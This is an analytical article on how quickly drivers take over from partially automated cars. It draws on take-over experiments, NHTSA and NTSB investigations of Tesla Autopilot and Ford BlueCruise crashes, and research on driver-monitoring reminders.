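*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The experiments gave an average take-over time for each of 520 conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

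That range suggests that 2.72 seconds is not a human limit. Drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to act when experimenters gave them more time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they feel they need to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and settle into the seat before they take the wheel.

Holding a phone or tablet slowed drivers by 1.33 seconds, whereas a visual task that left their hands free slowed them by only 0.29 seconds. One reason is that moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request to take over. In a handful of studies, drivers who had their eyes closed before the request were about 1.2 seconds slower.

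People responded one second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. Most of the 129 experiments tested the same people in several conditions, so their averages include many practised responses. An owner whose car fails to slow for a stopped vehicle has probably never practised taking over in that situation, and may well be slower than the average participant.

The averages also leave out the worst outcomes. A driver who hits the obstacle without reacting has no take-over time, so researchers exclude that driver from the mean. In de Waard's automated-highway experiment, half of the participants did nothing, so an average calculated in the usual way would describe only the other half and could look reassuring.

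Nearly all of this work used simulators, and only five experiments used real cars. Of the 129 studies, 116 date from 2015 or later. Gold and colleagues published before Tesla released Autosteer. Most of the field's results came too late to count as predictions about Autosteer, but they came before BlueCruise.

### Failures without a take-over request

Drivers got a take-over request in 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed. In the crashes that US agencies investigated, most drivers got no warning that the automation had failed, or got one only at the last moment.

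When researchers tested conditions with and without a take-over request in the same experiment, the request made people 0.58 seconds faster. Across all the experiments, however, the mean take-over time was slightly shorter in the 34 conditions without a request (2.40 seconds) than in those with one (2.75 seconds). This difference doesn't show that silent failures are easier to handle, because researchers mostly left out the request when studying partial automation, where participants knew they had to watch the road.

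In a simulator study of silent failures published in 2014, Strand and others compared drivers who had only adaptive cruise control with drivers whose car also steered, and made the automatic braking fail partly or completely. Drivers coped worse when the car also steered, and worse with complete failures than with partial ones. Complete failures may have been harder only because they leave less time, but drivers can also feel a car braking too weakly, whereas they feel no change when it doesn't brake at all.

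After a silent failure, a driver must notice the hazard, then decide what to do and do it. A loud tone cuts the time needed to notice to almost nothing, so an experiment that uses one mainly measures the time needed to decide and act. Without a tone, the time needed to notice depends on when the driver next looks up and whether she recognises what she sees. It can be longer than the time the hazard is in view, in which case she never responds to it.

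### How long the hazards were in view

NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in its detailed round to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. It was visible for between two and five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two seconds in eight.

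A car travelling at 70 mph towards a stationary vehicle covers 513 feet in five seconds. Braking at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, slows the car by about 15 mph every second and stops it in 234 feet. That leaves the driver 279 feet in which to react. The first row of the table uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a common assumption for an attentive driver, and the other rows use averages from Zhang and colleagues.

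| Time before braking starts | Distance covered before braking | Total distance needed to stop | Result if the obstacle is 513 feet away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds (attentive driver) | 154 feet | 388 feet | Stops 125 feet short |
| 2.14 seconds (mean for partial automation) | 220 feet | 454 feet | Stops about 60 feet short |
| 2.72 seconds (mean for all conditions) | 279 feet | 513 feet | Stops just as she reaches it |
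| 3.61 seconds (mean when holding a device) | 371 feet | 605 feet | Hits it at about 44 mph |

The overall mean happens to be almost exactly the longest delay that still lets the driver stop in time. If she is traveling at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a*, she must start braking when the obstacle is still *v*/(2*a*) seconds away at her initial speed. At 70 mph and 0.7 g, that is 2.3 seconds. This leaves her 2.7 seconds to notice the hazard and react if it is in view for five seconds, and 7.7 seconds if it is in view for ten.

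Some of the Teslas in the file were travelling slower than 70 mph and needed less room to stop. Steering into an empty lane can also take less distance than stopping. So in most of the 59 crashes, a driver with an average take-over time could probably have avoided the collision if she had started responding when the hazard appeared.

Braking could also have made the other crashes less severe. A driver at 70 mph who had the obstacle in view for three seconds and took 1.5 seconds to react would still hit it, but at about 41 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of a collision at 70 mph.

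### Too slow, or no response at all?

NHTSA also examined what drivers did before impact in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent, the driver did not brake or started less than one second before the crash. The same was true of steering in 78 per cent. The agency does not say how far the two groups overlap, but in at least 60 per cent of the incidents the driver must have neither braked nor steered until the last second, if at all.

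Slow take-overs should leave a different record. The driver in the last row of the table, who was holding a device, would brake hard for about 1.7 seconds before hitting the obstacle, so she would not be among NHTSA's 82 per cent. With the hazard in view for five seconds, she would fall into that group only if she waited at least 4.1 seconds before braking. That is slow, but an individual holding a phone could easily take that long. With the hazard in view for ten seconds, she would have to wait more than nine.

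Slow reactions could therefore explain many of the crashes in which the hazard appeared late, but they don't plausibly explain those in which it was in view for ten seconds, unless reaction time includes the time before the driver noticed the hazard.

The two sets of figures can be roughly combined. The hazard was visible for less than five seconds in 46 per cent of the crashes with timing data. If the incidents with braking data had the same mix, then in at least 36 per cent of them the hazard was in view for five seconds or more and the driver had not braked by the last second. This minimum assumes that every driver with less than five seconds was among the 82 per cent who had not braked by then. The real share is probably higher, since some drivers with little time will have braked promptly.

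An earlier NHTSA document from the same investigation covers a smaller group of 16 crashes, in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. According to NHTSA, where video was available, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 collisions with further data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Drivers who began an ordinary take-over as soon as the scene was visible would usually have acted before or during that period.

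The cars did not help drivers much in those 16 crashes. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of them, but only immediately before impact. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half, and Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before the collision. A warning one second before impact is of no use to a driver who needs two seconds to respond.

These records cover only crashes, so the 82 per cent does not measure how often drivers in general would fail to respond to a stopped vehicle. NHTSA also groups drivers who did nothing with those who acted in the final second, some of whom were presumably just beginning to take over. The 18 per cent who braked earlier and still crashed are the most likely to have made the kind of slow take-over that the experiments measure. Some of the drivers who did nothing may have been watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to act,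 as in the Volvo experiments.

Still, the crash data fit drivers who never began to respond much better than drivers who responded slowly. The simulator studies of the 1990s had recorded drivers who did nothing. Later experiments concentrated on take-over times and produced much better measurements of the drivers who responded. But their averages excluded those who did not respond, who were the most like the drivers in NHTSA's file.

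### San Antonio, second by second

The San Antonio crash has an unusually detailed record of where the driver was looking. He was following directions on the Ford's center screen to a charging station. Twenty-nine seconds before impact, the car showed a visual alert and sounded a chime because he had been looking away from the road for at least five seconds.

The stationary Honda came into the driver's clear view about 12 seconds before impact, 1,300 feet ahead on a straight, lit stretch of interstate. Eight seconds before impact, the car again gave the same alert, which it gives only after the driver has looked away for at least five continuous seconds. He must therefore have been looking away from at least 13 seconds before impact, and he missed the first four seconds in which he could have seen the Honda.

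The driver apparently looked up after the second alert, because the monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout the last five seconds and gave no further warning. A module in the car recorded his gaze five times a second during that period. He kept looking back at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. According to the NTSB's analysis, he looked at the road for about one second in total. Elsewhere, the report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds, which seems to be the length of his longest single glance at the road.

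Two seconds before impact, the camera on the steering column photographed the Ford's driver sitting upright and facing forward, with his head turned slightly to the right, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, and neither he nor the car had braked or steered.

At that speed, and with braking at 0.7 g, he had to start braking about 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. Even with the overall average take-over time of 2.72 seconds, he could have noticed the Honda as late as 5.2 seconds before impact, nearly seven seconds after it came into view, and still stopped. He never began to take over, though he had time to do so slowly.

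He had somewhat less time to respond than the 12 seconds suggest, because a driver can see a vehicle before he can tell that it has stopped. With little traffic around the Honda, his main clue would have been the growth of its image as he approached, which psychologists call looming. An object's apparent width doubles each time the distance to it halves. At 1,300 feet, a car six feet wide takes up about a quarter of a degree, or half the width of a full moon. Its apparent width doubled after six seconds, again after another three, and again after another one and a half. A driver watching from the start might reasonably have taken several seconds to realise that the car wasn't moving.

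The driver of the Chevrolet ahead of the Ford did avoid the Honda, narrowly, by moving into the right lane. She was controlling her own speed, which she estimated at 65 to 70 mph. The NTSB concluded from her account and the long view behind her that the Ford was not directly behind her, and that this was not a "cut-out", in which a vehicle moves aside and suddenly reveals a stopped one.

The NTSB interpreted the driver's glances using a simulator experiment that Horrey and Wickens published in 2007. Participants drove manually and sometimes looked at something inside the car. On rare occasions, a hazard appeared just after they looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds before they would hit it. They took an average of 2 seconds to respond after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after looking away for less than 1.1 seconds. They had more collisions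 after the longer glances and none after the shorter ones.

The comparison is useful but inexact. The San Antonio driver's looks at the screen mostly fell between the two groups in length, so no single look was long enough to explain the crash. The bigger difference is that he went back to the screen within half a second each time he looked up. Horrey and Wickens's participants needed about a second and a half to respond even after a short look away, which is more than the total time he spent looking at the road in the last five seconds. To respond, he would have had to keep his eyes on the road once he looked up.

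The driver may not have realised how little he was looking at the road. About two weeks later, he told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road" and did not remember any alerts, though the car had given him two in the last half-minute before impact. He had a reason to defend himself, but a driver who keeps glancing up could also sincerely believe that he is watching the traffic. The alerts failed to keep his attention on the road partly because a very brief glance reset their timer.

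### Culver City and obstacles that appear late

The Culver City driver may have had much less time. The NTSB's short case summary, *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*, describes a Tesla following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 at about 8:40 in the morning. A fire truck responding to an earlier accident was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on. The vehicle ahead moved right to go around the truck.

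The Tesla stayed in the lane and, because its cruise control recognised nothing ahead, accelerated and hit the fire truck at about 31 mph. The Culver City Observer reported that the forward collision warning sounded 0.49 seconds before impact and that the automatic emergency braking did not engage. At 31 mph, a car covers about 22 feet in that time but needs 46 feet to stop when braking at 0.7 g, so even a driver with a foot already on the brake pedal could not have stopped in response to the warning.

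According to Fortune (2019), the driver said he was looking forward but could not see the fire truck in time to avoid it because he had been behind a large SUV or pickup. Fortune also reports that an eyewitness gave a different account. The NTSB concluded that the driver was inattentive. If his account was right, take-over time matters more here than at San Antonio. To stop from 31 mph, he needed a clear view of the truck for about 2.5 seconds if he reacted in 1.5 seconds, or about 3.2 seconds if he took the average time to take over from partial automation.

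An obstacle revealed at motorway speed can leave a driver even less chance to avoid it. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's sensors tracked a vehicle moving out of the Ford's path two seconds before impact, when the stopped car was about 209 feet away. At 71 mph, the Ford needed about 240 feet to stop, even with no reaction time. If that vehicle had blocked the driver's view until then, braking could have reduced the force of the crash but not prevented it. A driver watching the road might still have had an earlier clue from the vehicle's swerve.

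About five years before the Culver City crash, Gold and colleagues tested drivers in nearly the same situation, in which a vehicle moved aside and revealed an obstacle in the lane. Their simulated car detected the obstacle immediately and sounded a tone, giving the driver at least five seconds to respond. In Culver City, the Tesla sped up, and its driver got a warning half a second before impact.

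## Reminders and monitoring meant to keep drivers attentive

A forward collision warning sounds only after the car detects an obstacle, and at Culver City it gave the driver half a second to react. Carmakers also try to deal with inattention before an obstacle appears. A driver monitoring system checks the driver's hands or eyes for signs of inattention and, if it finds them, reminds her to pay attention to the road. All six cars in the crashes the NTSB investigated had such a system.

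### What a steering wheel or a camera can detect

The Teslas in those crashes monitored drivers by measuring torque, the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. The NTSB called this a poor surrogate for attention, because driving is mainly visual and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

Steering-wheel torque is an unreliable sign of whether a driver's hands are on the wheel. In the 2015 Tesla Model S that crashed at Williston, the weight of the hands was enough to register. But drivers of the 2020 Model 3, studied in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), had to move the wheel slightly, so they could get a reminder while holding it still or avoid one by nudging it with a knee. Some other makers fit touch sensors, which can detect a motionless hand but not where the driver is looking.

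A camera can monitor attention more directly. Cadillac's Super Cruise, for example, used an infrared camera on top of the steering column to track the position of the driver's head. Head position alone can't show that a driver who is facing forward is looking down at her lap. Eye tracking can, but only if the camera has a clear view of her eyes. When trained staff reviewed the Model 3 videos by hand, they could not code the driver's glances for about a third of the basic reminders, often because it was dark or she was wearing sunglasses. Infrared cameras work better in the dark than ordinary video cameras do, but sunglasses are still a problem.

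Monitoring a driver's hands or eyes cannot detect what the driver expects to happen. The Volvo employees who watched an obstacle approach and waited for the car to avoid it were looking at the road, so even a perfect eye tracker would have rated them attentive until the collision. Some also had their hands on the wheel.

### Prompts on a test track

Two months before Tesla released Autosteer, NHTSA published a study of how to keep drivers attentive in cars with that kind of automation. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) put people in prototype automated cars on closed tracks, with other cars driving around them at highway speeds. An experimenter in the car handed them cards with tasks to do on a tablet, such as sending an email or looking something up online.

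In the first Level 2 experiment, 25 people drove for 90 minutes and received 18 requests to take control. They took 4.8 seconds on average to respond when the request was only a light, and 1.3 seconds when they also felt a signal through the seat. They responded to a red light in 2.9 seconds and a yellow one in 6.3, and sometimes missed the yellow one altogether. A carmaker could have used this result, though it isn't surprising, since someone typing an address into a tablet is unlikely to notice a small light on the dashboard.

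The second experiment tested reminders to look at the road. Its 56 participants each drove for three one-hour sessions. One group got a prompt after two seconds of not monitoring the road, another after seven seconds, and the third got no prompts. Each prompt began with a light. If the driver didn't respond within five seconds, the seat signal joined it, and after another five seconds a sound did too.

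People in the two-second group watched the road most over the whole experiment, but they didn't watch it any more just after a prompt than just before, whereas people in the seven-second group did. Comparing attention before and after a prompt makes the slower prompt look more effective than it was, because it went only to people who had been looking away for seven seconds. Their attention had little room to fall further, and some of them would have looked up soon anyway. The two-second prompt reached people before they had become so absorbed, and its benefit shows in how much they watched the road overall.

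Prompting had limits even on the track. Some participants ignored the light and waited for the seat signal. Blanco and colleagues thought that people absorbed in a task might feel obliged to finish it before responding. Average response times also rose from 2.4 seconds in the first hour to 3.0 seconds in the second and third.

The experimenters then made the car drift out of its lane while the participant was busy with the tablet. Only one of the 54 people who got an alert had to be told to take control, compared with 23 of the 49 who got none. If the three groups were about equal in size, fewer than 20 participants had gone without prompts, so at least a few of the 23 must have been getting them. Regular reminders did not ensure that a driver would catch a failure that came without an alert. But the experimenters assigned the tasks and chose moments when people were busy with them, so 23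 of 49 is a high estimate for drivers left to themselves.

The study just meets the October 2015 cut-off for a prediction. Tesla had presumably settled most of its own design by August, but people at other companies knew about the research while it was under way. Staff from General Motors and Google co-wrote the study, and its listed advisers included people from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Toyota, but not Tesla. The study also noted a commercial reason to keep reminders weak, since drivers who find them annoying may not buy the car.

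### Forty-one minutes at Williston

The driver in the Williston crash, a 40-year-old who often travelled for work, had bought his Model S new in 2015. On 7 May 2016 he left a job in Cedar Key, Florida, for another in North Carolina. Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes he drove, although neither highway he used was limited-access, the type Tesla's manual specified for Autopilot.

Above 45 mph, his car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" on the instrument panel after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, depending on conditions. At lower speeds it displayed the message only if it was cornering hard enough. If the car then detected no torque on the wheel, it sounded a chime, followed by a louder chime and a final message, and then slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. The driver could cancel the sequence at any stage by touching the wheel, as often as he liked.

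According to the NTSB, the message appeared seven times during the trip. Six times it was followed by the first chime, and it never reached the second. While Autopilot was on, the car detected torque on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 per cent of that time. The matching counts strongly suggest that the driver touched the wheel only when the car reminded him. He usually waited for the chime, much as some of the test-track participants had waited for the seat signal. The longest period in which the car did not detect his hands was nearly six minutes, enough to travel about seven miles at 70 mph.

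The Tesla driver's last recorded action was to raise his cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash. At 4:36 p.m. a truck coming the other way turned left across his side of the highway. The Tesla hit the trailer without braking and passed underneath it, losing its roof, then ran through two wire fences and broke a utility pole. It came to rest in a front yard about 910 feet from the truck. The Tesla driver was killed and the truck driver was unhurt. The car did not warn of the truck or brake for it because Tesla had not designed the equipment to recognise traffic crossing its path.

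Investigators never found out what the driver was doing instead of watching the road. Phone company records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash, but his phone and one of his laptops were too badly damaged to examine conclusively. His sister said she had received a text from him at 4:03 p.m., but investigators could not trace it to any device.

Four months later, Tesla's version 8 software shortened the wait before a reminder and locked drivers out of Autosteer for an hour, or until they restarted the car, if they needed warning on three separate occasions. The table compares the timing of its reminders with that of the test-track prompts and with the timing in a United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems that was due to take effect in early 2018.

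| System or rule | What sets off the first reminder |
|---|---|
| Test-track prompts, 2015 | 2 or 7 seconds without monitoring the road |
| Autopilot at Williston, above 45 mph | 1 to 5 minutes without hands on the wheel |
| Autopilot version 8, preferred roads, above 45 mph | 2 minutes without hands, or 3 minutes behind another car |
| United Nations regulation | 15 seconds without hands, then deactivation after 1 minute |

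Time with hands off the wheel and time with eyes off the road are different measures, but several minutes seems too long for a system to wait before reminding an inattentive driver, whichever it uses. A car travelling at 70 mph covers two miles in under two minutes.

If the Williston driver took his hands off the wheel when he last raised his speed, Version 8 would not have reminded him before he hit the truck, because its two-minute limit would not have expired for another nine seconds. Under the United Nations rule, he would have been warned 96 seconds before impact, and the automatic steering would have switched off 51 seconds before impact.

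The lockout could have made more difference. He got seven messages and six chimes in one trip, so if he had behaved the same way with a lockout, he would probably have lost Autosteer well before the crash. But he would have had a good reason to touch the wheel sooner, and could have avoided the lockout by doing so.

### Hands on the wheel before impact

The Williston driver's hands were off the wheel for nearly the whole trip. By contrast, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 11 collisions with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, a few years later, in which the car's sensors had detected hands on the wheel in the period before the crash. None of the 11 drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

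Nine of the 11 drivers had received no reminder until the last minute before the crash, and four of those had received none since they last switched Autopilot on. Elsewhere in the document, NHTSA counts only two drivers who got an alert in the last five minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the first count. By either count, most of these drivers met the monitor's requirements for most of the time before they crashed.

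In a wider set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second. This is weaker evidence, because a driver who looks up and sees a truck will grab the wheel. A torque reading also can't establish that the force came from an attentive driver's hands, and some owners deliberately defeat such checks. But the 11 crashes can be explained without tampering, because a person can rest one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone held in the other.

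When NHTSA closed its investigation in 2024, it wrote that drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". After comparing Autopilot's design with those of other makers' systems, it also called Tesla an industry outlier for the mismatch between Autopilot's abilities and its weak monitoring. The agency avoided simply comparing crash counts because most of the other makers learned of crashes mainly from customer reports.

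At Williston, part of the problem was that the car waited too long to remind the driver. NHTSA found that in most of the 11 later crashes the monitor had detected no reason to remind the driver, so a louder chime or an earlier reminder would not have helped someone whose hand was already on the wheel.

### Ford's five-second timer

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. BlueCruise's driver-monitoring camera seems to be the kind of improvement the NTSB wanted, and its five-second limit on looking away is within the range that Blanco and colleagues had tested. However, both Ford crashes exposed gaps in how BlueCruise judged attention.

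In the San Antonio crash, the weakness was in the alert timer, which the NTSB found would reset after even a brief glance at the road. If a 0.4-second glance is enough, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up without ever getting an alert, spending nearly 28 of every 30 seconds looking at something else.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives new cars safety ratings, adds up short glances and treats a driver as distracted once they total 10 seconds in any 30-second period. The San Antonio driver probably looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. His alerts and gaze record firmly establish about 10 of those seconds: one at the end of the long look that set off the first alert, five leading up to the second alert, and four in the last five seconds.

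On the lower estimate, the driver looked away from the road for 14 seconds, including four of the last five seconds before he reached the Honda. He had therefore reached the ten-second limit by the time he was five seconds away. A warning then would have left him about 2.6 seconds before he had to brake, slightly more than the average take-over time for partial automation. On the higher estimate, the warning would have come earlier. The calculation assumes that he had not looked at the road long enough to reset the count.

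He might not have responded, since he had only glanced up after the alert eight seconds before impact. But such a glance doesn't cancel a running total, which is its main advantage. The car could have continued the alert, or made it more insistent, until he had looked at the road long enough to see what was there.

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different limitation. A camera on the steering column can estimate the direction of a driver's gaze, but a phone held up in front of the driver may lie in the same direction as the road. NTSB investigators tested this with a driver who held a phone upright in front of a similar camera. The board concluded that Ford's monitor did not distinguish between watching the road and watching an object in the line of sight to it. The Philadelphia driver could therefore have used her phone this way without receiving an alert. She was probably using it, but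 she was also impaired by alcohol, so the limitation can't account for the crash by itself.

Adding up glances would not detect a phone held up near the driver's view of the road, because every second spent reading it would count as attention. A monitor would have to recognise the phone or the raised hand holding it. Monitoring may also encourage this behaviour, since a driver who knows that looking down sets off a chime has a reason to hold her phone higher.

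### A month of reminders

Mueller and colleagues studied what drivers learn from reminders over a longer period than a test-track session. The 14 participants had never used partial automation. After an hour and a half of training, each had a Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the car's display. Autopilot did not yet use the car's driver-facing camera to monitor drivers, so it still judged attention by torque on the steering wheel.

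The car's reminders began with a message and a flashing blue light on the central touchscreen. If the driver didn't respond, tones followed, and at the last stage the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip. The drivers got 3,858 reminders, an average of one every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. The number varied widely among drivers. Ninety-eight per cent of the reminders ended at the first, silent stage.

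Mueller and colleagues found that the drivers adapted in two ways between the first week and the fourth:

| Per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The drivers were learning how much inattention the system allowed. They triggered more reminders, but more often responded before the tones sounded. In the fourth week, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. The shares spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points.

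The reminders were poorly suited to directing drivers' attention to the road. In 52 per cent of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared. Because these drivers got a reminder even though they were following the instruction, they could reasonably learn just to nudge the wheel when the light flashed.

The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the touchscreen. Drivers spent about 77 per cent of the time looking at the road before a first-stage reminder and 56 per cent during it, while glances at the touchscreen rose from 12 to 32 per cent. The reminder lasted about three seconds on average. Thousands of these reminders got drivers to move the wheel, but in the ten seconds afterwards drivers looked at the road about as much as they had before.

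The last stage seems to have worked better. Autopilot locked drivers out 16 times during the month, nine times in the first week and only once in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects that person's behavior. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them did so within two seconds at least once. They may not have understood or read the message.

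The analysis had no comparison group driving without reminders. Without them, these drivers may have become even less attentive, in which case the fall in longer lapses is a real benefit. The researchers also looked closely only at the seconds around each reminder, so they could not measure how attentive drivers were over whole trips. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which paid for the analysis, was fairly hopeful because drivers had clearly changed their behavior in response to the alerts. But it also noted in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that short lapses could become so frequent that the attentive periods between them were worth little.

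The test-track study only partly indicated this. Its participants responded more slowly to prompts after the first hour, whereas the Tesla drivers put a hand back on the wheel about as quickly in the fourth week as in the first. This may be because drivers who ignored Autopilot's prompts for too long lost the use of it. A three-hour experiment would have shown slower responses, but drivers took days or weeks of ordinary driving to learn exactly when to respond and to treat the time before that as free.

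### The recall and the open questions

All of the Model 3 driving used software from 2021 and 2022, before Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars (23V838). According to NHTSA, the remedy was meant to make driver warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion.

Better warnings should help drivers like the one at Williston, whose car detected that his hands were off the wheel. They might also help drivers who don't notice a silent message on a touchscreen. It is less clear how they would help the 11 drivers who hit emergency and maintenance vehicles with their hands on the wheel. Helping those drivers would require changing how the car measures attention, which more noticeable warnings don't do.

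NHTSA evidently had doubts about the remedy too, and on 25 April 2024 it opened a recall query (RQ24009) into it. It is hard to tell from crash reports whether the remedy worked, because Tesla's cars don't automatically report most minor crashes. Staff could instead repeat the earlier analysis on cars with the new software, checking how long each hazard was in view and whether the driver had met the monitor's requirements. If they still found drivers who had their hands on the wheel but did nothing for eight seconds, the remedy would not have addressed the main problem.

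NHTSA also opened a defect investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024, after the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. In March 2026, before the analysis was finished, the NTSB wrote that the United States urgently needed standard performance requirements for driver monitoring, and pointed to the tougher tests that Euro NCAP and IIHS already used. Those tests affect a car's rating, but a manufacturer can choose to accept a poor rating.

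## Unsuitable roads, speeding and alcohol

A driver monitoring system starts working only after the driver has decided to drive, chosen a road and a speed, and switched on the automation. Any of those decisions can be bad. In two of the six crashes the NTSB investigated, at Williston and Delray Beach, the driver was using Autopilot on a road with cross traffic. In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking was using BlueCruise at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

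### Choices that experimenters make for the driver

In most experiments on automated driving, the researchers choose the road and the speed. Gold and colleagues put every participant on the same simulated freeway at 120 km/h with the automation on. Victor and colleagues used a lead car to control the speed on their test track. Letting participants choose their own speeds would make their reactions hard to compare, because some would reach the obstacle sooner than others. Researchers also want participants sober, unless they are studying alcohol.

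An experiment like this can show how well people supervise a system, but not whether they would choose to use it on an unsuitable road or after drinking.

Researchers had been calling such behavior "misuse" since at least 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley published the paper that the NTSB cites. The same paper used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for its users. Terms for blaming either the driver or the manufacturer therefore existed 18 years before Autosteer, but the paper did not estimate how often drivers would misuse a car.

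Experiments that measured these choices seem to be rare, with speed a partial exception. In a simulator study published in 1998, Marika Hoedemaeker and Karel Brookhuis found that people drove faster with adaptive cruise control than without it. The finding is early enough to count as a prediction, though only for Level 1 automation.

In a 2018 simulator study by Katharina Wiedemann and colleagues, 36 people took over from an automated car at blood alcohol levels of up to 0.08 per cent. At the highest level they took over more slowly and controlled the car less well. But the car had a Level 3 system that asked them to take over, and the researchers decided who would drink before driving.

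### Delray Beach

The driver in the Delray Beach crash was 50 and had bought his Tesla Model 3 the previous December, after researching the company's cars for several years. His wife told the NTSB that he was vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. Tests found no alcohol or common drugs in his body, and phone records showed no call or text at the time of the crash.

On Friday 1 March 2019 he left home at about 6:05 a.m. and took his usual route to work along US Highway 441. It was still dark. He switched on the cruise control at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, then Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. About two seconds after that, the car stopped detecting his hands on the wheel.

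Ahead of him, a truck was leaving a farm on the right. Its driver slowed at the stop sign but did not stop, then pulled out at about 11 mph to cross the southbound lanes and turn left. He said he thought an approaching vehicle had flickered its lights to let him go, but the Tesla's headlights had not changed.

The Tesla's driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the car hit the trailer. Neither he nor the car braked or steered before the impact, which killed him. The car lost its roof as it went under the trailer, then coasted another 1,680 feet.

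Ten seconds is far too short for the vigilance decrement to set in, or for the complacency that took 20 minutes to appear in the laboratory. If this driver relied on Autopilot too much, he must have formed the habit on earlier trips. He may have switched it on so that he could attend to something else, although investigators found no evidence of what that was. A reminder could not have helped, because at 69 mph the car would not have given one for about 25 seconds.

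The Tesla driver's speed probably mattered too, although the NTSB did not include it in the probable cause. Security video suggests that the truck began to cross about four seconds before impact, when the Tesla was roughly 400 feet away. With hard braking, the Tesla would have needed about 227 feet to stop from 69 mph, which left the driver less than two seconds to react. At 55 mph, he would have had more than three seconds from the same distance.

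### Two roads with cross traffic

The crash closely resembled the one at Williston almost three years earlier, in which a Tesla also went under a trailer that was crossing its path. The NTSB described US Highway 27A at Williston as a rural road with intersections and driveways. US 441 was much busier:

| | Williston, US 27A | Delray Beach, US 441 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Two lanes each way, grass median about 60 feet wide | Two lanes each way, earth median 25 feet wide |
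| Vehicles per day | About 8,800 | About 25,500 |
| Speed limit | 65 mph | 55 mph |
| Tesla's set speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |

The five miles of US 441 around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways and no traffic signals. At 69 mph, a driver passes a side road or driveway about every eight seconds on average. Guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its entrance each day.

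The software let drivers use Autopilot on both roads, regardless of what the manual advised, but it did distinguish between some kinds of road. Before reaching US 27A, the Williston driver had used Autopilot on an undivided two-lane road, where the software allowed speeds up to 5 mph above the limit. It classed US 27A as a "preferred" road and would have let him drive at 90 mph there. Tesla already used road data to limit Autopilot's speed, and could have used it to decide whether Autopilot should be available.

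### Who decides where the system is suitable?

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. It argued that a Level 2 system has more limitations than a more automated one, so its operational design domain matters at least as much. If the car doesn't enforce those limits, staying within them depends on drivers knowing and following the manual.

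Tesla did not formally respond to the recommendation, but during the Mountain View investigation it told the board that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that people could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

Tesla's position has some merit. An attentive driver can handle a crossing truck with Autopilot on, much as she can with ordinary cruise control, and an inattentive one is dangerous on any road. But the position depends on drivers staying attentive, which they had failed to do, and the type of road affects how much harm inattention can do. Neither Autopilot nor the emergency braking in these Teslas was designed to respond to crossing traffic, so on US 441 the driver was the only safeguard against a hazard that is largely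 absent from freeways. Tesla's position is also hard to reconcile with its own manual, which told drivers which roads were suitable.

The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that manufacturers limited the use of their systems. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would use its powers if it found a pattern of defects. After the Delray Beach driver died on the same kind of road, the board found that inaction by both Tesla and NHTSA had contributed to the crash.

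Limiting Autopilot to suitable roads would have made automatic steering unavailable on both trips. The Delray Beach driver might still have used cruise control, and might still have looked away, but he would have had to steer. Carsten and colleagues' results tentatively suggest that steering is what keeps drivers' eyes on the road.

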